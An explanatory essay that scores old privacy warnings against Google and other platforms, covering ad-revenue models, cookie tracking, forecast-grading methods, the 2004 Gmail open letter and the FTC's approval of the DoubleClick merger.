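# How well past warnings that tech platforms would become surveillance businesses held up, and what that implies for AI companies

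## What does it mean to call a company a surveillance business?

From the late 1990s on, privacy groups, regulators and scholars warned that the companies building the consumer internet would make money from what they knew about their users. Most of the warnings concerned Google, Facebook, Amazon, and American phone and internet providers. Enough time has passed to check those warnings, and doing so is useful now because companies that sell AI chatbots keep long records of what people type, need a great deal of money, and face similar warnings.

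People use "surveillance" to describe police wiretaps, supermarket loyalty cards and almost any website. A narrower definition, which some companies don't meet, is more useful for checking whether the warnings came true. A surveillance business is a company whose revenue depends on recording what identifiable people do and using the records to target or influence them. This definition is more modest than the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism, which also tries to explain why such companies arose. The definition only describes how a company earns money, so someone who likes personalised ads could accept it as readily as someone who hates them.

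### How a free service earns money

Search engines and social networks are free to use because advertisers pay for them. The company builds something people want to use, places ads beside it and charges advertisers for each click or each time an ad appears on a screen (an "impression"). It usually works on the product first and on making money from it later. Alphabet, Google's parent company, writes in its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with US regulators, that with new products "we generally focus first on user experience and then on monetization."

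Meta (2026), the parent company of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported that 3.58 billion people used its apps on an average day in December 2025. Its advertising revenue for that year was $196.2 billion, or about $55 for each of those people. Meta showed 12% more ads in 2025 than in 2024, and its average price per ad rose 9%. Together, these increases account for the 22% growth in its advertising revenue that year (1.12 × 1.09 ≈ 1.22).

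People will tolerate only so many ads, so a platform's revenue depends heavily on how much it earns from each one, and personal data mainly affects that amount. Suppose a maker of running shoes will pay $1 for a click. If the platform shows the ad to people at random and one in 500 clicks, it earns a fifth of a cent each time it shows the ad. If it can pick out people who are about to buy running shoes, and one in 50 clicks, it earns two cents, or ten times as much. These numbers are invented, but in general, a platform's expected earnings from showing an ad once are the price of a click times the chance of a click.

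A platform can raise that chance with contextual advertising, where it chooses ads based only on what is on the screen or in the query at that moment, such as a shoe ad beside an article about marathons or above the results for "best running shoes". Or it can use behavioural advertising, where it chooses ads based on a record of what a person did earlier or elsewhere. For example, it might show a shoe ad beside a weather forecast because the reader looked at shoes earlier in the week.

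Contextual advertising works very well for search, because people type in what they want. It works poorly beside a friend's holiday photos, which contain few clues to what the viewer might buy. A social network therefore has much more reason than a search engine to keep a record of each user.

### How a cookie follows a browser

On the web, the record has traditionally depended on a cookie, a small file that lets a site or ad network recognise the same browser again. An ad network fills advertising space on many other companies' sites. It can track a browser across those sites because the browser assembles each page from pieces that can come from different companies' computers.

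Suppose someone opens an article about marathons on a newspaper's site. The newspaper's server sends the article with an instruction to fetch an ad from an ad network. The network returns the ad and a cookie containing an arbitrary number, 48213. The next day the same person opens a pasta recipe on a site that uses the same network. When the browser requests an ad, it sends the cookie back, usually with the address of the site. The network can now record that 48213 read about marathons yesterday and is looking at pasta today. Neither site learns about the visit to the other, because a browser returns a cookie only to the company that set it. The network has a record of both visits, and of the person's visits to every other page that carries its ads.

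The number stands for a browser and contains no name, but the ad network's owner can link 48213 to an account once the user signs in to another service it runs. Ad networks long cited the missing name as reassurance. Some browser makers have pushed back against this tracking. Apple's Safari, for example, blocks cross-site cookies by default. But companies can also identify people through accounts they stay signed in to, without such cookies, and the largest platforms have billions of these accounts.

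### Collecting, combining, targeting, selling

Complaints about data can refer to four different acts: collecting it ("they have my data"), combining it across services ("they know everything about me"), using it to target people ("those ads follow me around"), and selling it or handing it over ("they sell my data"). A company that does one of these may not do the others.

Joan, an invented user, has hurt her knee. On Monday she searches for "knee pain after running". On Tuesday a physiotherapy clinic confirms her appointment by email, and the company that runs the search engine also provides her email account. On Wednesday she adds a $140 pair of cushioned running shoes to her basket in an online shop and leaves without paying.

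Collecting happens on all three days, even if nobody has plans for Joan. The search engine logs her query, perhaps to catch fraud or improve its results. The mail service has to store the message to show it to her, and the shop has to remember the basket. This leaves three separate files, each holding one fact. Joan has lost very little so far, but a thief could steal the files, a court could demand them, or a company could find a new use for them years later.

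Combining starts when the search company joins Joan's query to her email, which it can do because she used one account for both. It can add the shoes if the shop carries the company's advertising code. The joined record supports conclusions that none of the separate files did: Joan runs, her injury is bad enough to need treatment, she will see a physiotherapist on a known date, and she is reluctant to pay $140. A merger or a rewritten privacy policy can therefore change what a company knows about people even when it collects the same amount of data.

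With targeting, the company uses the record to decide what Joan sees. This is the stage at which it starts to earn money from the record and to influence her with it. A maker of knee braces pays for each click on ads shown to injured runners, so Joan sees an ad for knee braces beside the football results. The brace maker does not receive her name or her file, but if she clicks, it learns that this visitor is probably an injured runner. The same record could also determine which price a shop offers her or which political message she sees.

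Selling or handing over data means that the record itself leaves the company, whether or not anyone pays for it. A data broker may buy it, a partner's app may get access to it, or the police may obtain it with a warrant. This makes Joan worse off because the company can no longer control the copy or reliably delete it, and she doesn't know who has it or whether it might next reach a health insurer.

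Critics and companies often talk past each other about the difference between targeting people and selling their data. A company can truthfully say "We do not sell your data" while collecting and combining data on an enormous scale and using it for targeting. Companies that make money by targeting ads have a commercial reason to keep the records to themselves, since an advertiser with its own copy would have less need to come back. A company can also hand over data without targeting anyone, as when a phone company passes call records to a government agency.

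### Three hard cases

Under this definition, a company is a surveillance business if it records what identifiable people do, uses the records to target or influence them, and depends on doing so for revenue.

A person should count as "identifiable" even if their name is unknown. A network that recognises browser 48213 every day for a year can single out the browser's user and treat them differently from everyone else, which is what matters for targeting. European data-protection law similarly lists online identifiers among the things that can make a person identifiable.

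It is harder to say when a company's revenue depends on its records of individuals. A rough test is to ask how much of that revenue it would keep if it had to delete those records tomorrow.

A bookshop that recommends titles based on past purchases meets the first two conditions, because it keeps a record of each customer and uses it to influence what that customer buys. Without the record, the shop would still sell books, though probably fewer, so it is not a surveillance business. But this is a matter of degree. The shop would become a surveillance business if it began charging publishers for places in the recommendations and came to depend more on those fees than on book sales.

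Oddly, a phone company that keeps call records for billing fails this test, even though its records are more intimate than the bookshop's and, if it charges by the call, its revenue depends on them. It fails the second condition because it uses the records to work out what customers owe, not to target or influence anybody. It would still fail the definition if it gave the records to an intelligence agency, since that would not be how it makes money. Many people would reasonably call that surveillance, but the definition covers a way of doing business, so anyone scoring a warning about state access to phone records has to score it as a claim about handing over data.

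The third case is a search engine that chooses ads only by keyword. Even if all its revenue comes from advertising, it is not a surveillance business, because it would earn the same if it deleted each user's data as soon as the results page loaded. It may keep logs for other reasons, but its income does not depend on them. A high share of revenue from advertising is therefore weak evidence on its own that a company is a surveillance business, since that depends on how the company chooses its ads.

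### The four subjects and their money

Google, founded in 1998, first earned money by licensing its search technology to other websites, and from 2000 it sold text ads matched to search words. At that point it was close to the keyword-only engine. In 2025 advertising brought in $294.7 billion of Alphabet's $402.8 billion in revenue, or 73%. The share is falling, since advertising grew 11% that year while the cloud computing business grew 36%. For the second quarter of 2026, the trade site PPC Land (2026) reported advertising revenue of $81.6 billion out of $119.8 billion in total revenue, or 68%.

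Alphabet does not report how much of this revenue depends on records of individuals. It divides its advertising revenue by where the ads appeared. In 2025, $224.5 billion came from search and the company's other own pages, such as Gmail and Maps, $40.4 billion from YouTube, and $29.8 billion from other companies' sites and apps. Most of the first figure comes from search, where advertisers can rely most on keywords alone to target ads. The 73% is therefore better read as an upper limit on Google's dependence on behavioural advertising than as a measure of it. Google does still depend on it, and Alphabet tells its investors that technologies that "affect our ability to personalize ads could harm our business."

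Meta fits the definition more closely than any of the others. Facebook opened in 2004 and sold ordinary banner ads in its first years. Its parent company, which took the name Meta in 2021, earned 97.6% of its $201.0 billion in revenue from advertising in 2025. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) gives figures that work out to the same share for the third quarter of 2026, $63.06 billion out of $64.60 billion. People scrolling through a feed don't type a query that an ad can be matched to, and Meta lists its "dependency on data signals" among the risks to its business. In the European Union it has to offer users a version with less personalised ads, and in January 2026 it said it had agreed further changes to that version with the European Commission.

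Amazon started as an online bookshop in the mid-1990s and still earns most of its money from shopping. According to Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026), advertising made up $68.6 billion of its $716.9 billion in sales in 2025, or 9.6%, up from 8.2% in 2023. The rest came from its own stores, fees from outside sellers, subscriptions and cloud computing, nearly all of which would survive the deletion test. But its advertising business is large, bringing in more than YouTube's ads and about a third as much as Meta's.

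Phone and internet providers have always charged their customers directly, once by the minute and now mostly by the month. Verizon, one of the largest, took in $138.2 billion in 2025, according to the investor site Zacks. Verizon (2026) reports that $58.0 billion of its $68.7 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from "service revenues and other" and the rest from wireless equipment. Its income statement has no separate line for advertising. The company expects about $93 billion this year from mobile and broadband service alone. By revenue, then, a provider looks like the phone company in the second hard case. Critics worried about its position, because nearly everything a customer does online crosses the provider's network. Deep packet inspection, which means reading the content of internet traffic as it passes through, could in principle give the provider a fuller record than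 any single website has.

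## How can an old warning be scored fairly?

Suppose a critic wrote in 2006 that an internet provider could read its customers' traffic with deep packet inspection. That was already true, because the equipment existed. The critic's skill as a forecaster depends on whether they correctly predicted whether the provider would use the equipment and make money from it. Old warnings often mix what a company could do and what it would do in one sentence, and readers who know what happened next tend to read a prediction into whichever words fit the outcome.

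### From a sentence to a verdict

In an invented example, a privacy group warns in March 2003 that the company behind a free email service "could use people's private messages to build profiles for advertisers and insurers."

The sentence contains two claims, one about targeting ads and one about handing data to insurers, and each needs its own score. Real documents, such as the open letter about Gmail that privacy groups sent to Google in 2004, contain more claims. Each claim gets the date its author first published it, even if a later book made it famous.

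Before looking for evidence, the scorer then writes down what would count as fulfilment. For the advertising claim, the scorer might write: "Before the end of 2026, the company will choose some of the ads it shows its users from a stored record of what their messages said." Replacing "could" with "will" means the claim can turn out false. "Stored record" rules out contextual advertising. "Some of the ads" sets a low bar because the group didn't say how many.

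The group gave no deadline either, so its claim counts as correct if it came true at any time up to the day of scoring. Because 23 years is a generous window, the verdict should appear with the lag between the warning and the start of the practice. If the company began the practice in September 2009, the lag is six and a half years, and readers who think that is too long to count as foresight can discount the verdict. For a practice that began in secret, the lag ends on the actual start date if documents reveal it, and otherwise on the date of the first public evidence.

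There are four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | What it might look like for the email claim |
|---|---|---|
| Came true | Everything in the reworded claim happened, by the author's date if there was one | The company stores topics from users' messages and picks ads from them |
| Came true in part | A substantial part happened, or all of it happened after the author's date | It does this only with the senders' names, not with what the messages said |
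| Did not come true | The time ran out and nothing of the kind happened | It matches ads only to the message on the screen |
| Cannot be scored | Reasonable readings lead to different verdicts, or the evidence isn't public | It targets ads, but nobody outside knows whether messages feed into them |

If a warning includes a reason, the reason should be scored separately, because anyone applying the lesson to another company needs to know whether the reason held up. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of well-known futurists in 2022, gives an example from the business writer Patrick Dixon. Dixon predicted in 1998 that careful people would back up their data online, and they do. But his reason was that a backup would take thousands of floppy disks, when disks holding 50 times as much as a floppy were already common. Similarly, a critic could be right that a company would mine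 its users' email but wrong that investors would force it to.

### Sentences with "could" in them

The statement "The company could build profiles" is true whether or not the company ever builds them. For this reason, Luu refused to score any sentence in which the physicist Michio Kaku wrote that something "may" happen.

Throwing out every warning that says "could" would be too harsh on privacy groups, though, because people who accuse a company in public have legal reasons to hedge. A reasonable compromise is to look at the rest of the document. If the group asked a regulator to step in, or described the company's motive for the practice, it evidently thought the practice was likely, and the scorer can reword the sentence with "will" and mark it as reworded. If the group described only what the technology allowed, the claim cannot be scored as a forecast. It may still be worth checking whether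 the practice happened, because the share of feared practices that companies eventually adopt is useful to know even when nobody predicted them with confidence.

Other vague words cause the same trouble. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure the accuracy of old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, and thought it was hard to learn much from them. Some were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. But a 1964 forecast predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or millions or billions.

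Muehlhauser points out that a vague forecast can still be scored if every reasonable reading of it leads to the same verdict. This is the best correction for vagueness available, but it doesn't help with a warning that a company will "abuse its users' trust", which reasonable readers could score differently. Precise forecasts can also be uncheckable if the necessary facts are private. A claim about what happens on a company's own servers may be impossible to check until a lawsuit or a leak reveals the facts.

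### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975), Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of an obscure event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. For some students, an extra sentence reported one of the endings as fact. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account.

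Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and knowing the outcome raised the estimate in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have known.

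The students also disagreed about which facts mattered, depending on who they thought had won. Students who thought the British had won rated the importance of a sentence saying that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Someone searching a 20-page complaint for a prediction of Facebook's later conduct could make the same error.

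Attempts to repeat this study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists one success, with 890 people in 2021, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. The bias itself has much wider support. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reports more than 800 papers on it and gives examples from labour disputes, terrorist attacks and medical diagnoses.

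Asking people to set the outcome aside may help. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew how an event had ended rated that ending 58.85% likely on average, then 49.22% when the researchers asked them to judge as if they didn't know the outcome. That drop is about as large as the usual hindsight bias. Still, given Fischhoff's result, I wouldn't rely only on people trying to ignore what they know.

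It is safer to settle the wording of the claim from the document alone, then read what sceptics wrote at the time. A correct warning means more if informed people called it absurd than if everyone already agreed with it.

### The warnings people remember

People quote old warnings mostly because they came true. Suppose critics make 100 warnings and 20 come true. If people remember all 20 but only 8 of the 80 failures, the remembered warnings have a success rate of 71% (20 out of 28), while the rate for all 100 is 20%.

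Forecasters do this to their own records too. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed to be right 86% of the time, and supporters repeated the figure. Luu checked a list of predictions that one supporter had cited and found that 4 of the 59 that could be scored were correct, or 7%. As Luu notes, someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to talk about.

The correction is to choose warnings by a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as every complaint that one group filed in a given period, and to score every claim in each document, including the embarrassing ones. Luu took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia for this reason. They did so badly that Luu added some better forecasters from memory for contrast, which Luu admits could bias the comparison. No rule can recover warnings that nobody kept, so any success rate for old warnings is probably somewhat too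 high.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. For example, a group might warn that an internet provider will sell its customers' browsing records, which leads a regulator to open an inquiry and the provider to drop the plan. The forecast would then be wrong even though the group was right about the company's plans.

If somebody prevented the outcome a warning predicted, the verdict should still be "did not come true", because it records what the company did. The scorer can note the prevention if there is evidence that the company had a plan, that a particular person or body intervened, and that the company stopped because of the intervention. Without these conditions, people could excuse any failed warning by claiming that they had stopped the outcome.

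Some warnings rule out in advance the excuse that people prevented the harm by acting. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". When this didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". Trying to prevent something also doesn't prove that the effort worked. In the 1990s, Microsoft's executives predicted in internal memos that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system unless Microsoft stopped it. Microsoft tried to stop it, but the browser became the more important platform anyway.

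### Why not use a Brier score?

Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability a forecaster stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happened and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

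Averaged over many forecasts, the score penalizes overconfidence. If eight out of ten warnings come true, a critic who gave each one an 80% chance averages 0.16. A critic who gave each one 99% averages 0.196, which is worse, because each of the two misses scores nearly 1.

The penalty for overconfidence can be large. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as very likely by 2000, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that a panel later judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. If Kahn and Wiener meant 90% for each item, their Brier score is 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser also considers that Kahn and Wiener may have meant something between 65% and 90%. At 65%, their score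 is still 0.29.

Privacy warnings almost never came with numbers, so this calculation is rarely possible. A scorer could translate "likely" into 70%, but people use such words for very different probabilities, so the result would mostly measure the translation. Otherwise, a scorer can only count how many claims came true, which doesn't distinguish a critic who was sure from one who was guessing. Counting also rewards safe predictions, so a critic who warned only that websites would show more ads would score very well.

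### What happened when people graded old forecasts

Eight experts rated each of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. The experts differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most about plainly worded items, such as satellites broadcasting directly to homes, and least about items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

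*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), which assembled the panel, found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to computing already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which let forecasters extend the trend. This is encouraging for warnings about what companies would become able to do with data, but it is much weaker evidence about warnings of what they would choose to do.

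In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reported on a larger attempt. Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked the research group Arb to grade the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who owed their fame to their stories and not to accurate forecasts. Arb collected about a third of their nonfiction, pulled out the predictions, and had contractors grade them as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". These are the results for predictions that looked 30 or more years ahead:

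| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated how hard each prediction was when it was made, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). On the hard ones, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, while Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Karnofsky concluded that the three writers had done about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person might.

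Luu thinks Arb's scoring is far too generous. Arb marked as "unambiguously right" both a prediction that something "may well" happen and a passage about computers in professional sport that was mostly questions. Luu would have scored neither, and would have counted near misses as misses. Even so, Luu accepts that a stricter count would leave the three writers well ahead of the professional futurists, the best of whom scored 10%.

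Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about Kurzweil, whose 1999 predictions for 2019 a group of volunteers graded. Karnofsky cites the volunteers' finding that false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one, and calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objects that the published percentages pooled every rating, even though volunteers chose which predictions to skip. If you average the ratings for each prediction instead, only 3 of 105 round to "true". Luu is right about the arithmetic, but much of the remaining disagreement is over how much credit a forecaster deserves for being nearly right.

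The choice between strict and lenient grading can matter more than the forecaster's skill. Luu applied both standards to the programmer Steve Yegge, who made nine gradable predictions about computing in 2004. Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 under the strict standard and between 7 and 8 with credit for getting the direction right. Keeping "came true in part" as a separate verdict lets readers score privacy warnings both ways, counting partial successes as either failures or successes.

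## Did Google do what its critics said it would?

The earliest warning about Google's business came from its founders. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford, described their prototype search engine in the paper *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They wrote in an appendix that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

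Brin and Page gave an example from their prototype, where the top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a search engine that took money from phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to those companies. They also described another kind of bias, in which a search engine could move "friendly" companies up the results and competitors down without anyone noticing.

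Google began to sell ads two years after Brin and Page published the paper. The warning in the paper's appendix has nothing to do with personal data, though people often quote it as proof that the founders foresaw what Google would become. Elsewhere, Brin and Page regret that researchers can rarely get records of what people search for, because companies consider the records commercially valuable.

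The general forecast of bias is too vague to judge right or wrong. If "biased" means that advertisers can pay to rise in the ordinary results, Google has always denied allowing this, and no court has found that it does. If it means that ads take up more of the page, the forecast came true, since Google now shows up to four ads above the first ordinary result when a search looks commercial.

Brin and Page's remark about friendly companies is specific enough to check. They wrote "could", but they explained the motive and used the danger to argue for a search engine run by academics, so it is fair to treat the remark as a prediction. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for a practice that began in 2008, giving its own shopping comparison service a prominent place in search results while demoting rival services. Google said it was only making shopping results more useful,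 but the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. The prediction came true after about ten years, with Google favoring its own service.

### The Gmail letter

Google announced Gmail, a free email service, on 1 April 2004. It planned to pay for Gmail by having software read incoming messages and place related ads beside them. Five days later, 26 organisations and five individuals signed the World Privacy Forum's *Open Letter to Google Regarding Its Proposed Gmail Service* (2004), in which they asked Brin and Page to suspend Gmail until Google had dealt with their concerns.

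Their main complaint was about the scanning itself. Google went ahead with it but had already announced the plan, so the signatories deserve no credit for predicting it. At first the software matched each ad to the message on the screen, which is contextual advertising. In June 2017 Google said that it would stop using the contents of free Gmail accounts to personalise ads later that year, as was already the case for the version it sold to businesses. This met the signatories' first request, 13 years after they made it.

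The signatories' second claim was that Google could correlate what it learned from email with data from its search engine and from Orkut, its social network at the time. Google replied that it had no intention of doing this. The signatories thought this reply meant little unless Google committed to it in its privacy policy, and wrote that "Google needs to make its promises in writing."

In March 2012, almost eight years after the signatories made their claim, a new privacy policy allowed Google to share data about a user between services such as Gmail and search. From 2013, someone who asked the search engine about their flight could get an answer that Google had taken from the airline's confirmation email. Many users probably liked this, but it is the correlation the signatories had described.

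The signatories also thought linking Europeans' email to their search histories might break European law, which required informed and specific consent. In January 2014 the French data-protection authority fined Google €150,000, partly because it had combined data across its services without a legal basis. This warning also proved correct, although the fine was tiny for Google.

#### Police and intelligence agencies

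The claim about law enforcement is harder to judge. The signatories wrote that Google could "by choice or by court order" use its scanning system for the police. They cited as precedent a case in which the FBI had obtained an order forcing a car navigation company to turn its system into a listening device. They didn't mention that a federal appeals court had ruled against the FBI the previous November, because the eavesdropping disabled the emergency service that drivers were paying for.

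In June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* published documents from the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden about PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained data from internet companies. One slide dated the start of collection from Google to January 2009. PRISM worked differently from what the Gmail critics had described, though people often cite it as proof that they were right. The government gave a company particular identifiers, such as the email address of a foreign target, and the company had to hand over the matching communications. Google denied giving the government direct access to its servers. In the terms of the first section, this was handing over data, and the government could have demanded the same data from an email provider that showed no ads.

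A better match came in 2014, about ten years after the claim, when police in Houston arrested a man after Google found child abuse images in his Gmail account and reported him. Google's software compares images with a list of known ones. US law requires companies to report such images if they find them but doesn't require them to look, so Google was scanning private mail by choice and passing on what it found. The claim came true only in part, because Google used a different scanner from the one that chose ads, and there is no public evidence that a court has forced it to search everyone's mail.

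#### Other companies and governments

The signatories made one forecast without much hedging, writing that many companies "and even governments can and likely will walk through the email scanning door".

Yahoo also scanned mail to choose ads. Its terms allowed this by 2011, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2018 that it was still doing so after Google had stopped. Microsoft instead attacked Google for reading people's mail in a 2013 advertising campaign called "Scroogled". The forecast was that "many" companies would copy Google, and one large company did, so this part of it came partly true.

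The warning about governments came true at Yahoo in 2015, if press reports are right. Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software to search all its customers' incoming mail for information that US intelligence officials had specified. Yahoo called the report misleading. Google said it had never received such a request and would refuse one.

The signatories' reason for expecting this doesn't hold up as well. They thought scanning email for ads would get people used to having their messages scanned and leave behind systems that others could use. But the *New York Times* reported that the system Yahoo adapted for government use was one for catching spam and child abuse images. In their letter, the signatories had accepted spam filtering as common practice and called ad scanning "fundamentally different". Any email provider that removes spam has to scan every message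 automatically, so a ban on ads in Gmail would not have removed the danger.

#### A change of course at Google

Finally, the signatories wrote that Google might one day decide to make money from the "large stores of consumer data" it had gathered from people's private messages. Google's first ads were based on the message a user had open, but the signatories feared that it would begin to use the data it had stored.

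In April 2014 Google added a sentence to its terms of service telling users that its systems analysed their email, including when it was stored, for purposes such as tailored advertising. The critics' claim had come true within ten years, and perhaps sooner, because Google may have begun before it told users. In 2017 Google stopped analysing email for advertising.

Some of the letter is too vague to score. The signatories expected Gmail to lower people's expectations of privacy, which may well have happened, but they didn't say how to measure it. Apart from those passages and the scanning Google had announced, the letter makes six claims. Four came true and two partly came true. That is a strong record, although the signatories set no deadlines and most of the claims took seven to eleven years to come true. Treating "could" as "will" also favors them, because a critic who lists many dangers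 without ranking them will look good if the company grows as much as Google did.

### Two forecasts about DoubleClick

In April 2007 Google agreed to pay $3.1 billion for DoubleClick, which supplied the software that many websites used to show ads. DoubleClick set a cookie through those ads, so it could follow a browser from site to site. This gave it data on much of what people read online, while Google had data on their searches.

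DoubleClick had tried to add names to its records before. In 1999 it bought a data broker that held people's names, addresses and offline interests, but sold it at a loss after protests and a government investigation, according to ProPublica's *Google Has Quietly Dropped Ban on Personally Identifiable Web Tracking*. Brin now said privacy would be Google's "number one priority" in designing new kinds of advertising. Google also promised in its privacy policy that it would target DoubleClick's ads using only information that did not identify people.

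The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had signed the Gmail letter, and two other groups filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices mergers and deceptive business practices. The groups wrote that buying DoubleClick would let Google track both a person's searches and their visits to websites, according to BetaNews' *FTC Asked to Block Google-DoubleClick Merger*. Auchard (2007), in *Privacy groups challenge Google's DoubleClick deal*, quoted their prediction that Google would have access to more information about consumers' online activities than any other company in the world.

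The groups wanted DoubleClick to remove user-identifying cookies from its records before the merger. Nicole Wong, a Google lawyer, said the complaint had no basis. She said Google depended on its users' trust and added, "We can't imagine taking any actions that would undermine these relationships." The NewStandard quoted her reply from the *Washington Post*.

#### Why the FTC let the purchase through

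The FTC closed its investigation on 20 December 2007 by four votes to one. The majority considered three ways in which the purchase could harm competition:

- Google and DoubleClick might already be rivals. The majority found that they did not compete directly in any relevant market.
- They might have become rivals, because Google was developing its own software for serving ads. The majority thought competition in that market was already vigorous, and that Google's entry would probably have made little difference.
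- Google might use DoubleClick's software to push advertisers and websites towards its own service for matching them. The majority thought this was unlikely because DoubleClick had no market power.

The majority also thought combining the companies' data was unlikely to harm competition among the firms that match advertisers with websites. On privacy, they wrote that the law gave them no authority to block a merger, or attach conditions to it, for reasons unrelated to competition. They added that privacy problems extended to the whole online advertising industry, and published proposed principles for behavioural advertising the same day. They also said the agency would "act quickly" if Google engaged in unlawful tying, which means making customers take one product to get another.

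#### Harbour's dissent

The fifth commissioner, Pamela Jones Harbour, wrote that she dissented because she made "alternate predictions" about the market (Harbour, 2007, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*). She asked why Google would pay billions for DoubleClick if it did not intend to combine the two companies' data.

DoubleClick's contracts seemed to stand in the way, because they gave each client the rights to the data DoubleClick collected for it. In a footnote, Harbour described how Google could get around this, and credited the idea to "several concerned third parties". Suppose DoubleClick's cookie identifies a browser as 48213 and Google's cookie identifies the same browser as 7706. While the companies are separate, neither can tell that the two numbers refer to the same browser. But every request from the browser also carries an IP address, a number that identifies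 its internet connection.

One evening the browser's user searches for "Golden Delicious" and then opens a cooking site that carries DoubleClick's ads. Google's log now shows cookie 7706 at a certain IP address, and DoubleClick's log shows cookie 48213 at the same one. If a single company holds both logs, it can match the addresses and record that the two cookies belong to the same browser, without using any client's data. The cookies stay linked even if the IP address changes the next day.

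People in a household usually share an IP address, so a single match could link a parent's searches to a teenager's browsing, although repeated matches would correct most of these errors. Harbour thought it highly likely that most users would appear in both logs while their IP address stayed the same, because each company reached so many people.

She also explained what Google would gain. A search for "apple" could be about fruit or computers. A company that knew whether the user had been reading *Cooking Light* or *MacWorld* could tell which, and choose ads to match.

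Harbour complained that Google and DoubleClick had made "no binding commitments" about their data. The companies said they didn't intend to merge their datasets, and she suggested that the FTC could have held them to that by requiring a firewall between the two for some period, with rules that let auditors check it. She also predicted that the purchase was likely to "tip" both search advertising and display advertising, which appears on pages other than search results, in Google's favour. She noted that Google had stopped working on its own ad-serving software once it announced the deal, and that DoubleClick had just opened an exchange where advertisers could bid for space on websites.

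### What Google did with the data

Google completed the purchase in March 2008 and introduced what it called interest-based advertising a year later. When a browser loaded a page with Google's ads or played a YouTube video, Google could add the topic of the page or video to a record attached to the DoubleClick cookie. Someone who often read about dogs would go into a category for pet owners and might then see dog food ads on a news site. Users could view or change their categories, or opt out.

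Google began this behavioural advertising less than 15 months after Harbour's dissent. But it left out people's searches and the names on their accounts, so it had not yet combined data in the way she and EPIC had predicted. Google's 2012 privacy policy combined data across its own services but still kept DoubleClick's records separate.

Google had promised not to combine DoubleClick's cookie data with personally identifiable information unless users opted in. On 28 June 2016, it deleted that promise and wrote instead that it "may" combine people's browsing with the information in their accounts. The date comes from a history of Google's privacy policies that Oracle, a business rival, submitted to the British government. ProPublica reported that the new setting was on by default for new accounts, while existing users had to agree to it. The request they saw had titles such as "Some new features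 for your Google account". Journalists mostly described the change as giving users more control over ads, and almost four months passed before ProPublica reported the deleted promise.

Google told ProPublica that it had updated its ads system to suit people who use several devices, and that the change was "100% optional". The update makes commercial sense. If someone sees a shoe ad on a phone and buys the shoes on a laptop, Google can't link the cookies on the two devices to show the advertiser that the ad worked, unless the person uses the same account on both. The change was optional for existing users, but people who opened new accounts had to find the setting and turn it off.

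Google also objected to one detail, saying it didn't currently use keywords from Gmail to target ads on the web, according to a note in Common Dreams (2016), which republished the story. Nobody has shown this to be false, but the denial didn't cover ads inside Gmail, which Google was still choosing partly by scanning messages.

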